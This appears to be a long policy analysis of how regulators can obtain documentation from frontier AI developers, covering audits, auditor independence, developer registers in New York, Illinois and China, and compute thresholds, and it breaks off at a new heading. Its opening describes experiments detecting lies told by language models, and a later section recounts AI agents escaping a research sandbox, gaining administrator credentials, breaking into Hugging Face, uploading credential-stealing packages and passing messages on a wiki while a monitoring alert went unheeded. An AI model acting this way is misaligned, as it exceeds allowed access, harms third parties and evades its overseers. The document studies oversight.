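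For the last task, the auditor tried to detect lies told by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, it scored 0.90 on average. Access to a single hidden layer raised the score to 0.98, and with that layer the auditor scored 0.92 from only 100 transcripts. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing. But auditors with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and only 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds. On some of the unfamiliar kinds, auditors did worse with more access.

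A developer that refuses to open up its model can sometimes compensate by allowing auditors more queries. This works well for measuring unfair treatment and only partly for detecting lies. It doesn't work at all for detecting whether the developer is doctoring the answers, which is the case a regulator would care about most. A statute that fixed one level of access for every audit would give too much for some purposes and too little for others, so the Illinois standard of what is "reasonably necessary" looks sensible by comparison.

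The experiments are weaker evidence about large audits of real companies. Two of the three used tiny models, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance, which no auditor does. The experiments also covered only testing. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending the method to internal documents and logs, but nobody has yet measured how many of a developer's records an auditor must read to produce reliable findings.

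### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Illinois and California both forbid tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, and Illinois also bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. But a developer in Illinois chooses its own auditor and can switch the next year, so an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to write a favorable report.

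Accenture's ties to Anthropic show how hard the Illinois rule will be to apply. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The evaluators' open letter argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. A lawyer for Accenture could reply that a commercial partnership isn't a financial interest in the other company, since the Illinois act doesn't define "financial interest".

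According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them. In August, METR announced about $71 million in new donor commitments over six months.

But a developer can withhold access as well as money. METR and Redwood praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and they stood by their findings. To their credit, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Although they were unpaid, they softened their approach at least slightly because they needed to be invited back.

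One reason to require access by law rather than leave it voluntary is that an auditor with a statutory right to see the records has less to fear from annoying the developer. The auditor would have even less to fear if the state chose the auditor and billed the developer. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its act, so it could collect the money the same way.

### Too few experts

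The security consultant Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that people with the same access as employees have as much to read as employees do, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell sells security services, but the Hugging Face inquiry supports his point. According to Mother Jones, its three researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

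Even six auditors per company would be hard to find. Fifteen developers would need 90, three times the 30 employees that Gardhouse and colleagues counted at METR. If developers succeeded in barring evaluators from working for two of them at once, concurrent audits could not share staff.

The Illinois audit needs fewer specialists than an embedded evaluation. It applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and much of it is checking whether a company did what its framework says, which an experienced compliance auditor can learn to do. Technical experts would still have to judge the test results. Steady demand for legally required audits should also attract large firms, as Anthropic's money has attracted Accenture. But a firm big enough to audit several developers every year will probably want to sell them other services or buy their models for its clients. The small nonprofits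 have fewer such ties, but there are very few of them.

Auditors also become targets once they hold several developers' secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### A report in place of the records

Critics of audits also say that a regulator that reads only an auditor's report is still relying on a summary. An auditor may miss something that an official with a different remit would notice. If the regulator's staff never read the original documents, they won't learn how to interpret them, and the regulator will depend on auditors permanently.

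An official can use a good audit report to work out which three documents out of 3,000 to ask for. In the EU, where the Commission can already demand a developer's records under Article 91, an audit would help it make more precise requests. Illinois requires the auditor to describe the nature of the information it reviewed, which could serve the same purpose, but the act gives officials no express right to ask for the documents the auditor describes.

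Redactions make the problem worse. METR's November report on Anthropic, which was separate from the embedded work, drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could publish its estimates. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

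That is a decent reason to keep the figures from competitors, but not from a supervisor who is bound to secrecy. Illinois already has most of the necessary protection in law. Its act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests if they come into the state's possession. The drafters evidently thought officials might one day hold these documents, but gave officials a right only to the redacted version. An amendment of a sentence or two would let the agency and the attorney general read the whole report.

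## The case for a register of developers or models

From 2028, officials in Illinois will notice a missing audit report only if they know which companies are required to produce one. Advocates of a register think every channel for obtaining documentation has this weakness. If a regulator has never heard of a developer, it can't request the developer's safety file, send an auditor, or compare the developer's test results with a rival's. The remedy they propose would require little work. Each developer would tell the government who it is, whom to contact and perhaps which models it has built.

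Even without a register of developers, officials have often ended up with some kind of list. BIS would have one under its proposed rule, and the European Commission has one for systemic-risk models.

A list also lets officials see which companies haven't sent a required summary. If six companies send one to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) this quarter, OES can't tell whether others should have too. With a list of nine companies, an official could identify the missing three and phone them the same day.

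### A registry of models

In July 2023, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, then Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and technology publisher Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models. They wanted the government to know which models existed and who was responsible for them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest version of the idea. Hadfield co-wrote the paper, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it.

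Part of the argument for a register comes from ordinary company law. A business that registers has to name an agent who can accept legal papers, so anyone who wants to sue it, including the government, knows whom to serve. Companies in many industries also tell regulators what they make. Food plants that supply American consumers give the FDA their names, addresses, product categories and contacts. Chemical companies in the EU register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year, along with safety data.

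For each model in the registry, the developer would enter its size, the computation used in training, the amount, type and origin of the data, and an outline of the architecture. The developer would also describe the hardware, the security measures, the results of any evaluations, and how it monitors the model after release. A supervisor would then have much of the technical description, the compute record and the evaluation results without asking for them. The proposed entry doesn't include safety frameworks, internal-use risk assessments or incident records, although McKernon and colleagues suggest that governments could later link the registry to an incident database.

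Developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public, so a model that a company kept for its own researchers might never appear on the register. That is a serious gap in a proposal meant to help governments monitor the most advanced AI.

McKernon and colleagues try to keep the burden on developers low. A developer could group related models into a family and keep details only for the most capable ones. It would check its entries twice a year and mostly report information it already had. The government would protect sensitive entries.

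The register would be enforced mainly by requiring businesses that use frontier models to check that the models were registered. A hospital, for example, would ask for proof of registration before signing a contract, and a developer that had ignored an official's letters might care more about losing the sale. These checks would also help the registrar find unregistered developers. Fines on developers, set as a percentage of annual turnover, would be a backup.

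The threshold for registration is hard to set. McKernon and colleagues wanted it just above the most capable models in use in September 2024, so that companies wouldn't have to register existing models. They would measure parameters, computation and training data separately, because each is a rough guide to what a model can do. But a threshold fixed in 2024 would now cover many models well behind the most capable ones. The registrar would have to keep raising it or accept a much longer list.

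The proposal expressly excludes licensing and mandatory safety standards, on the grounds that tests and standards for AI are still too immature for officials to decide with confidence who should pass. A developer could therefore enter a bad test result in the register and release the model the same day, as long as it had broken no other law.

### New York's register

New York has chosen a register of companies that contains much less information. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on November 10. Large frontier developers have 52 days from that date to register, until January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect.

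The act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. A company based elsewhere has to register if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in New York. But the revenue test again leaves out well-funded laboratories with no product, the kind of company a supervisor is most likely to overlook.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the act's section on registration, bars large frontier developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, its main address and its New York offices. A privately held company must also list everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, and many such companies will have no owner that large. The developer must also name three contacts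 to receive official inquiries, but the act doesn't say that anyone must answer them.

A company renews its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The state publishes the list of companies without their contact details.

New York charges large developers pro rata shares of the state's cost of administering the act rather than a fixed fee. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the budget for computer systems and staff at $10.4 million. If ten companies split that amount equally, each would pay about $1 million.

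The body in charge is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a very new part of the state's Department of Financial Services. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September, with more to follow. Department staff who already worked on technology and cybersecurity have been helping to set up the office.

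A company that fails to file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, as in Illinois. It also owes its share of the costs, so it can't save money by staying off the list. However, the daily penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act doesn't define, and a defence lawyer would probably use this drafting flaw to contest the penalty.

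The attorney general can seek much larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, when a large developer fails to transmit a required document. She could argue that a disclosure statement counts as one. In November her office announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI laws, the National Law Review reports. But a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers.

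Mondaq notes that developers must renew their disclosure statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. The Illinois agency can use its list to check for missing audit reports. New York has no audit requirement, so its list will mainly help it collect quarterly summaries and recover its own costs.

### What New York gains over California

New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so the public will learn almost nothing new about a model from New York's law. The law differs usefully from California's in the powers it gives the state.

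| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Official list of large developers | No | Yes, published |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer may set another reasonable one by telling OES | Any other schedule needs DIGIT's agreement |
| Adding reporting duties | Largely left to the legislature | DIGIT may consider more by rule |
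| Largest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million after a first violation |
| Who pays for the supervisor | The act sets no charge on developers | Large developers |

Most of these advantages don't depend on registration. California could shorten its incident reporting deadline, raise its fines or give OES a say over schedules without registering any companies. New York's wording on incidents is also better, because a developer can't delay the deadline until it finishes its investigation.

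The list does help New York collect fees and identify companies that haven't reported. The state can't bill a company it doesn't know about, and billing developers should give DIGIT a steadier budget than annual requests to the legislature would. DIGIT can also check the quarterly summaries it receives against the list. Under current guidance, reported by the National Law Review, developers must file within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter. If the first reporting period is January to March 2027, DIGIT should know by the end of April which registered companies have sent nothing. As in California, a company could still reply that it assessed no risks that quarter.

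DIGIT's power to make rules may be more valuable than the register. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, DIGIT may consider requiring further information, including what a developer learned after a critical safety incident. It could try to use this power to obtain the developer's internal investigation, which the short incident report leaves out. California's OES has no similar power to fill gaps in SB 53. DIGIT could use its power without a register, but having companies' contact details would make it easier to tell them about a new duty.

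New York's new research centre at Binghamton University also gains little from the register. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* says more than 80 scientists will contribute, using a $500 million public-private computing partnership. It adds that they can study only what companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models. A Californian university with enough computing power could do the same work.

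The register is untested, and until the act takes effect, nobody knows how many companies will be on it, how the state will divide the cost among them, or whether DIGIT will pursue a company that fails to register. DIGIT's first annual report isn't due until January 2028, but the published list will provide an earlier test. If it includes a company that officials and journalists had overlooked, advocates will have good evidence for registration. If it includes only expected names, the register will have done little to reveal unknown developers, though it may still help with bills and deadlines.

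### Cost, volume and evasion

Guha and colleagues doubt that registration would work well in practice. They warn that the criteria for registering may not match risk, and that a registry would face problems of volume, evasion and coordination between agencies. Cuéllar, one of the co-authors, had himself called for a registry. These positions are compatible, because a person can think a registry is worth having and still expect a badly designed one to fail.

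The warning about risk is well founded. Guha and colleagues cite researchers who used a small, specialised model on an in-house server to search for toxic molecules. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 candidates that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX. Such a model would fall far below New York's computing threshold. McKernon and colleagues accept the point and want extra caution about specialised models in dangerous fields, such as biotechnology. But each field added to a registry brings in more universities and small companies, and the registry soon loses the simplicity that made it attractive.

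The number of entries is a weak objection to New York's version, because its revenue threshold limits the list to a handful of rich companies and one clerk could maintain it. The objection is stronger against a registry of models, since developers release new versions every few months and modify old ones in between. Grouping models into families would help, but companies and officials would then argue about when a new version was different enough to need its own entry.

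Evasion is harder to dismiss, because a developer near the computing threshold can choose a way of counting that keeps it below, and outsiders can rarely check. Counting later fine-tuning and affiliates' revenue closes the easiest loopholes, but New York still relies on companies to report honestly. A developer determined to hide won't register, so the register works best on companies that would probably have answered a regulator's letter anyway.

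Completing New York's form costs a trivial amount for a company with $500 million in revenue. The objection about duplication is stronger, because New York and Illinois ask for much the same information on different schedules. New York's act allows DIGIT to accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own, but it has no similar provision for the disclosure statement. If 20 states adopted the same requirement, a developer could owe 20 statements and 20 payments without having shown anyone a risk assessment. McKernon and colleagues recommend common formats and mutual recognition, under which one government would accept a registration made with another. A single federal registry would be simpler still, but Congress would have to create it.

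A detailed registry of models would also create a security risk, because it would put descriptions of several companies' most valuable models in one database that thieves and foreign intelligence services would want to break into. New York avoids most of this risk by collecting so little information, but as a result, officials learn nothing from its register about how a model works.

Guha and colleagues also warn that registration may undermine independent evaluation. The rule that customers must use only registered models could make an American researcher hesitate to download an openly released model that its foreign developer never registered, even to find out whether it was dangerous. A legislature could prevent this by exempting research and testing.

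### Whether registers grow into licences

Critics fear that a register will become a licence. They can point to New York's law, which already bars large developers from operating without a filing. They can also quote advocates such as McKernon and colleagues, who deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation but list licensing, limits on access to the most powerful models, and mandatory off switches among the things it could make possible. Hochul is considering adding emergency shutdown mechanisms to New York's law, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

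China offers the best test of this fear because its filing system is several years old. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. They must describe the algorithm and provide their own assessment of it. On paper, the system is a register, because Article 25 gives officials 30 working days to accept and publish a complete filing, and they must explain why if they turn away an incomplete one.

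In August 2023 China brought in rules that require a security assessment, as well as the algorithm filing, for public generative AI services that can influence opinion. In practice, the regulator has also run a separate filing procedure for chatbots, which companies complete before they launch. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023, after it received official clearance. Under a technical standard issued in February 2024, companies are to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample.

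Chinese officials call both procedures *bei'an*, or filing, but the one for chatbots works as a licence. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt. The whole process took months. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

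The critics are therefore right that a filing system can turn into something much stricter, and in China it took only 17 months. But the 2022 register didn't cause the change by itself. The government added a substantive test and let officials hold back any service that failed it. China also had different aims. McKernon and colleagues note that it designed its registry mainly to manage AI's effect on public opinion. Officials with that aim naturally want to see a chatbot's answers before the public does.

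Defenders of registration reply that a register becomes a licence only when the authority may refuse an entry. The designs differ on this point:

| Register | What goes on it | When | May officials refuse an entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal by McKernon and colleagues | Models, with technical details and test results | Before public release | Not on safety grounds |
| New York | Large developers, with owners and contacts | By January 1, 2027, then at least every two years | The act gives no such power |
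| Illinois | Large developers, with owners and contacts | From January 1, 2027, then every year | The act gives no such power |
| China, algorithm rules of 2022 | Algorithms, with a self-assessment | Within ten working days of launch | Only if the papers are incomplete |
| China, filing for public chatbots | Services, with a security assessment | Before public launch | Yes, in practice |

The reply is mostly convincing, but New York's act requires a disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and DIGIT decides what that is. A hostile office could demand a full safety evaluation as part of the form, call every answer incomplete, and then say that the developer had no current statement and was operating illegally. A court might well stop this, since the section deals with owners and addresses. The legislature could remove the doubt by adding a sentence saying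 that a statement takes effect when the state receives it.

Doing without a register also does not protect developers from licensing. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the federal government's request, even though the government had no register. California has no register either, and its agencies already want baseline standards and independent testing before deployment.

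## Whether a regulator without a register can find the right developer in time

A regulator may not know that a developer exists. It may know the developer but not that a particular model exists. Or it may know about both but learn of a danger only after the model has done harm. A register of companies helps only with the first of these problems, which is probably the rarest at present.

Frontier developers seldom hide, because they need investors, staff and customers. BIS chose the recipients of its 2024 survey without a register, and the European Commission wrote to more than 30 companies. In the spring of 2026 the Commission knew that Anthropic's Mythos existed but had no power to demand access to it, and a register would not have given it that power any sooner. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a spokesman promising to secure access, if needed, once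 the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

### What makes a developer come forward

Without a register, the law has to specify an event that obliges a developer to act. The usual choices are reaching a set level of training compute or revenue, releasing a model, selling to a regulated customer, and having an incident.

A compute trigger can identify a developer earliest, because the developer knows how large a training run it is planning. BIS would have asked for plans six months ahead. A revenue trigger works late. California looks at revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales for the year pass $500 million in February 2027 won't count as large until January 2028. A release trigger misses any model that stays inside the company. A sale to a bank or a device maker usually comes even later than release, and the regulator learns of it from the customer. An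 incident trigger works only after an incident has happened, which is too late, and only if somebody notices it.

Whether a regulator can find a developer also depends on where the law sets its compute threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. This is five times the EU threshold of 10²⁵, so EU law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. But it is half of California's threshold of 10²⁶. If the developer has trained nothing larger, it isn't a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois. It owes those states no framework, release report or incident report, and neither state register would list it.

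Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so more than another 5 × 10²⁵ operations would take the model over the state threshold. But the developer could train ten separate models of the original size, using 5 × 10²⁶ operations in all, and remain outside all three state laws. California's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, encourages but does not require the companies it covers to report incidents involving smaller models.

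### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that duties should depend on a company's size rather than on any one model's properties. American law already treats many banks and insurers this way, because their products change quickly and a failure in one part of a firm can make all its products riskier.

Lawmakers use training compute as a rough guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it became much less reliable in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. Its results improve with the computing power it uses while answering, which a training-compute threshold doesn't count. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's vetoed bill, yet it outperformed many frontier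 models at mathematics and coding.

Compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy, and it isn't obvious whether the extra computation belongs in the total. Two states could adopt the same compute threshold and still disagree about whether a given model exceeds it.

Some dangers don't come from a single model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might own a highly capable agent with little information about biological weapons and a weaker model with too much, and the two could be more dangerous together than either alone.

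Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a law covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Anthropic's June framework used the same figure as one of its tests. A covered company might report regularly on major new capabilities and dangerous behaviour in any model it was training, storing or running. Officials could then learn about an internal model without already knowing it existed, and nobody would have to decide when an altered model became a new one.

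This would make a supervisor's search much easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and those firms change more slowly than their models. Their test, like Anthropic's, would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no product.

A private company's research budget is as hard to see from outside as its compute, and a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few companies. They are probably right about American firms, but a firm that keeps its accounts in Hangzhou would be harder to check.

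They say less about dangerous capabilities spreading to cheaper models, and admit they have no very good answer to that problem. The developer of the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP model might spend far less than $1 billion a year, in which case the EU's compute threshold would cover it but a spending threshold would not. A legislature worried about both kinds of company should therefore cover any company that meets either threshold.

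### Four developers and every channel

The table shows how a supervisor might learn about a model from four kinds of developer. The new laboratory in the third case has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations but earns less than $500 million. The foreign developer in the last case publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

| Channel | Famous developer releases a model | Model used only inside its developer for months | New laboratory, large compute, small revenue | Foreign open-weight developer, no local office |
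|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing US federal powers | Officials can ask at once | Officials can ask, if they suspect the model exists | Officials must first hear of the laboratory | Officials can ask but will struggle to enforce |
| Filings to other regulators | Partial, through investors, banks or device makers | Very little | Nothing until it sells shares or finds a regulated customer | Only what a regulated customer knows |
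| EU notices and requests | Notice and technical file; a full report if it signed the Code | Disputed | Notice, if it is bringing the model to the EU market | The same duties, but fines are hard to collect |
| California filings | Public report by release | Quarterly summary of any assessment, from large developers | Short report at release; incident reports | Depends on the developer cooperating |
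| Voluntary testing | Often before release | Only if the developer offers | Only if the laboratory offers | Testers can download the model after release |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Yearly | Yearly, if the auditor looks at internal use | None | None, unless it is large and complies |
| New York and Illinois registers | Names a company everyone knows | Names the company but not the model | Omits the laboratory | Omits it, unless it is large and comes forward |
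| Proposed register of models | Entry before release | No entry | Entry before release | Customers may notice that it is missing |

A register does little to help a regulator find a well-known developer, and nothing to help it find a model used only inside a company. The useful ways to learn about internal models are to require developers to describe what they are doing internally or to send someone in to inspect it.

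New laboratories are the best reason to have a register, but the revenue test in New York's and Illinois's registration rules leaves them out. Removing the test from those rules would fix this. New laboratories would have to fill in a short form, and the states could still reserve the expensive duties for companies with high revenue.

No channel gets much documentation from the foreign developer, which can ignore a registration form as easily as a supervisor's letter. Officials can at least test an open-weight model without permission, but only once it is available for anyone to download. The proposal to make local businesses check a register before using a model would be more effective here than fines, because the supervisor can take action against those businesses.

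### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

Every regulator had already heard of OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it was difficult to learn what was happening inside OpenAI.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began on May 8, when an agent facing an impossible task tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, the service that supplied software packages to OpenAI's research environment. By May 26 agents had succeeded, and an internal team had seen some of this unauthorised access. On June 26 agents in a hacking evaluation gained administrator credentials for Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

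Artifactory stopped working on July 4. Responders discovered the administrator-level break-in on July 5, took the affected service offline, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on July 6. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. By July 8 agents had reached the internet again through another flaw, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

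So before the attack, OpenAI should have had records of an alert, two investigations and a report to a supplier. A supervisor who read them together would have had good reason to ask whether the tests should resume. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

Several officials might have demanded those records. The FTC could have ordered a special report, and BIS could have sent questions under Section 705, which was in force that month. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have issued a subpoena if he had suspected a violation. He also had a binding agreement with OpenAI from its 2025 restructuring that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). But none of these officials is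 known to have had a reason to ask. The Commission's power to demand documents began 20 days after the attack ended.

Federal officials came closest. News of their approval of GPT-5.6 came on July 8, the same day the agents got back onto the internet. A version of GPT-5.6 was involved in the attack, but an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. OpenAI's account of the July 5 discovery mentions telling JFrog about the flaw but doesn't mention telling any authority.

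### When the authorities found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The company also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. On July 20, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day.

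European officials later said that OpenAI had informed them before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If so, the Commission probably learned of OpenAI's role on July 20 or 21, about eight weeks after OpenAI's team first saw agents getting onto the internet. A source told Business Standard that OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed by July 23, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*.

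According to these accounts, OpenAI told officials quickly once it understood what had happened. Most of the delay occurred because the people inside the company who saw the early signs didn't recognise how serious they were. A register listing OpenAI's address would not have helped a supervisor find out any sooner.

OpenAI probably would not have had to report the attack even if it had been on the New York and Illinois registers either. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that both states define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. According to Mission Local, a California emergency services official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

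Arnold and Llerena would give officials regular information about unreleased models, since developers will usually be the first to run their most capable systems. They would also set minimum contents for risk assessments, because a company that had to report only the assessments it chose to make would have a reason to make fewer.

LawAI published *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* alongside proposals for California. One proposal would require frontier developers to report qualifying incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, regardless of compute. The attack shows why this would help. OpenAI describes its internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but public data don't show whether either exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Because the duty would depend on the company rather than the model's compute, nobody would have to settle that question before the state received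 a report.

Other incidents took longer to surface. LawAI says OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI agents also spent two months passing messages on a dormant German wiki, where they made about 18,000 posts. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* that outside researchers discovered this activity. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which wouldn't say when the report had arrived.

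By September 25, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about unexpected activity by its models. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites newspaper reports that the Commerce Department and the SEC were among those affected. Both agencies can demand documents from some AI developers, but knowing about OpenAI had not prevented its agents from interfering with the agencies' websites.

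Nobody outside OpenAI has yet published a full account of what the company knew and when. METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. Their review covered events from July 7, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), or from June 26, according to Mission Local, so it left out May. The AI Office may learn more, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, though lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches.

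### Cloud records, chip sales and tips

A regulator can look for unknown developers without waiting for them to register. Training a large model takes so much equipment that other companies are likely to notice. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that during training, so 10,000 of them would need about 145 days to perform 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A cloud company that rented out the chips for that long would know which customer was paying for them.

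A cloud provider may not know what a customer is doing, because serving a popular chatbot can take as many chips as training a frontier model. Cloud records also omit developers that own their data centres, and a customer could divide its work among several providers. These records are therefore better for finding developers to investigate than for proving that one has crossed a threshold.

The United States has no general requirement for cloud companies to report such customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to report foreign customers training large models that could help with hacking, but it had not finalised the rule when the executive order behind it ended. The proposal would not have covered an American start-up. BIS's separate reporting rule would not have covered the example above either, because the run is at half the rule's compute threshold and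 the cluster is at about a tenth of its hardware threshold.

Chip sellers also know their biggest buyers. Export licences give the Commerce Department some records of foreign sales, but a domestic buyer needs no licence, and a laboratory may get its chips from a reseller or leasing company rather than the manufacturer. A regulator may be able to infer from chip sales that somebody is building a large cluster, but can learn little from them about which model will run on it.

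Of these sources, only whistleblowers are likely to reveal an internal model. The EU has opened a reporting tool for them (Fortune, 2026), and California protects some employees who come forward. But an employee has to recognise the danger and be willing to risk their career by reporting it. Several OpenAI staff saw parts of the problem in May and June, but none is publicly known to have told an authority before the attack. Reporters and outside researchers have been better at finding incidents, but usually after the agents had left traces on someone else's site.

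With perhaps 15 companies training frontier models, these signals and news coverage are probably enough for a supervisor to know which companies to write to. They would not be enough if cheaper training raised the number to 150. A serious incident traced to a developer no supervisor had heard of would also show that officials had relied on them for too long.

Before then, BIS could use Section 705 to ask the large cloud companies which customers had rented more than 10,000 advanced chips for at least two months, then find out what any it didn't recognize were doing. Finding even one unknown laboratory training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations would be a strong argument for a register based on compute, with no revenue test.

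## Whether the law lets regulators obtain, protect and share the documents

A developer's lawyers will look for grounds to refuse a demand for documents, and United States law offers several. The agency may lack authority or have skipped a required procedure, or the demand may force the company to speak against its will or give up its trade secrets. Even an official who obtains a document may have no right to share it with the colleague who needs it. A registration regime would remove very few of these obstacles.

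### The right to ask

An agency has only the powers a legislature gives it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that federal officials would need a new act of Congress before they could approve or block AI models, partly because of the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation for rules of great economic or political importance. Demanding documents is a much smaller step and usually rests on an older, clearer statute.

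The leading case on such demands is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to report how they were obeying an earlier order. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and set a low bar for future ones. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing and may ask simply to check that the company is obeying the law.

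Later courts have added that a demand may not unduly disrupt or seriously hinder a company's normal operations. A request for the full record of one biological test would easily meet this condition, but a request for every message a developer's researchers sent in two years might not, though a judge would more likely narrow it than reject it. Relevance is harder to show, because an FTC lawyer who wants the test record has to connect it to consumer protection or competition.

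Inspection is harder. Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck this rule down 5–4 because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing punishment. A supervisor can provide that chance by sending a letter with a deadline and going to court if the developer refuses. It would generally need consent or a warrant to arrive unannounced at a data centre and start copying files.

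The exception is for "closely regulated" industries, of which the Court counted only four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. A register would not bring frontier AI under the exception. The Court held that Los Angeles hotels did not qualify, even though they needed a licence and had to post their rates and meet sanitary standards.

In the EU, the AI Act lets the Commission request whatever it needs to judge compliance, and a document is relevant if it serves that purpose.

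### Nine laboratories or ten

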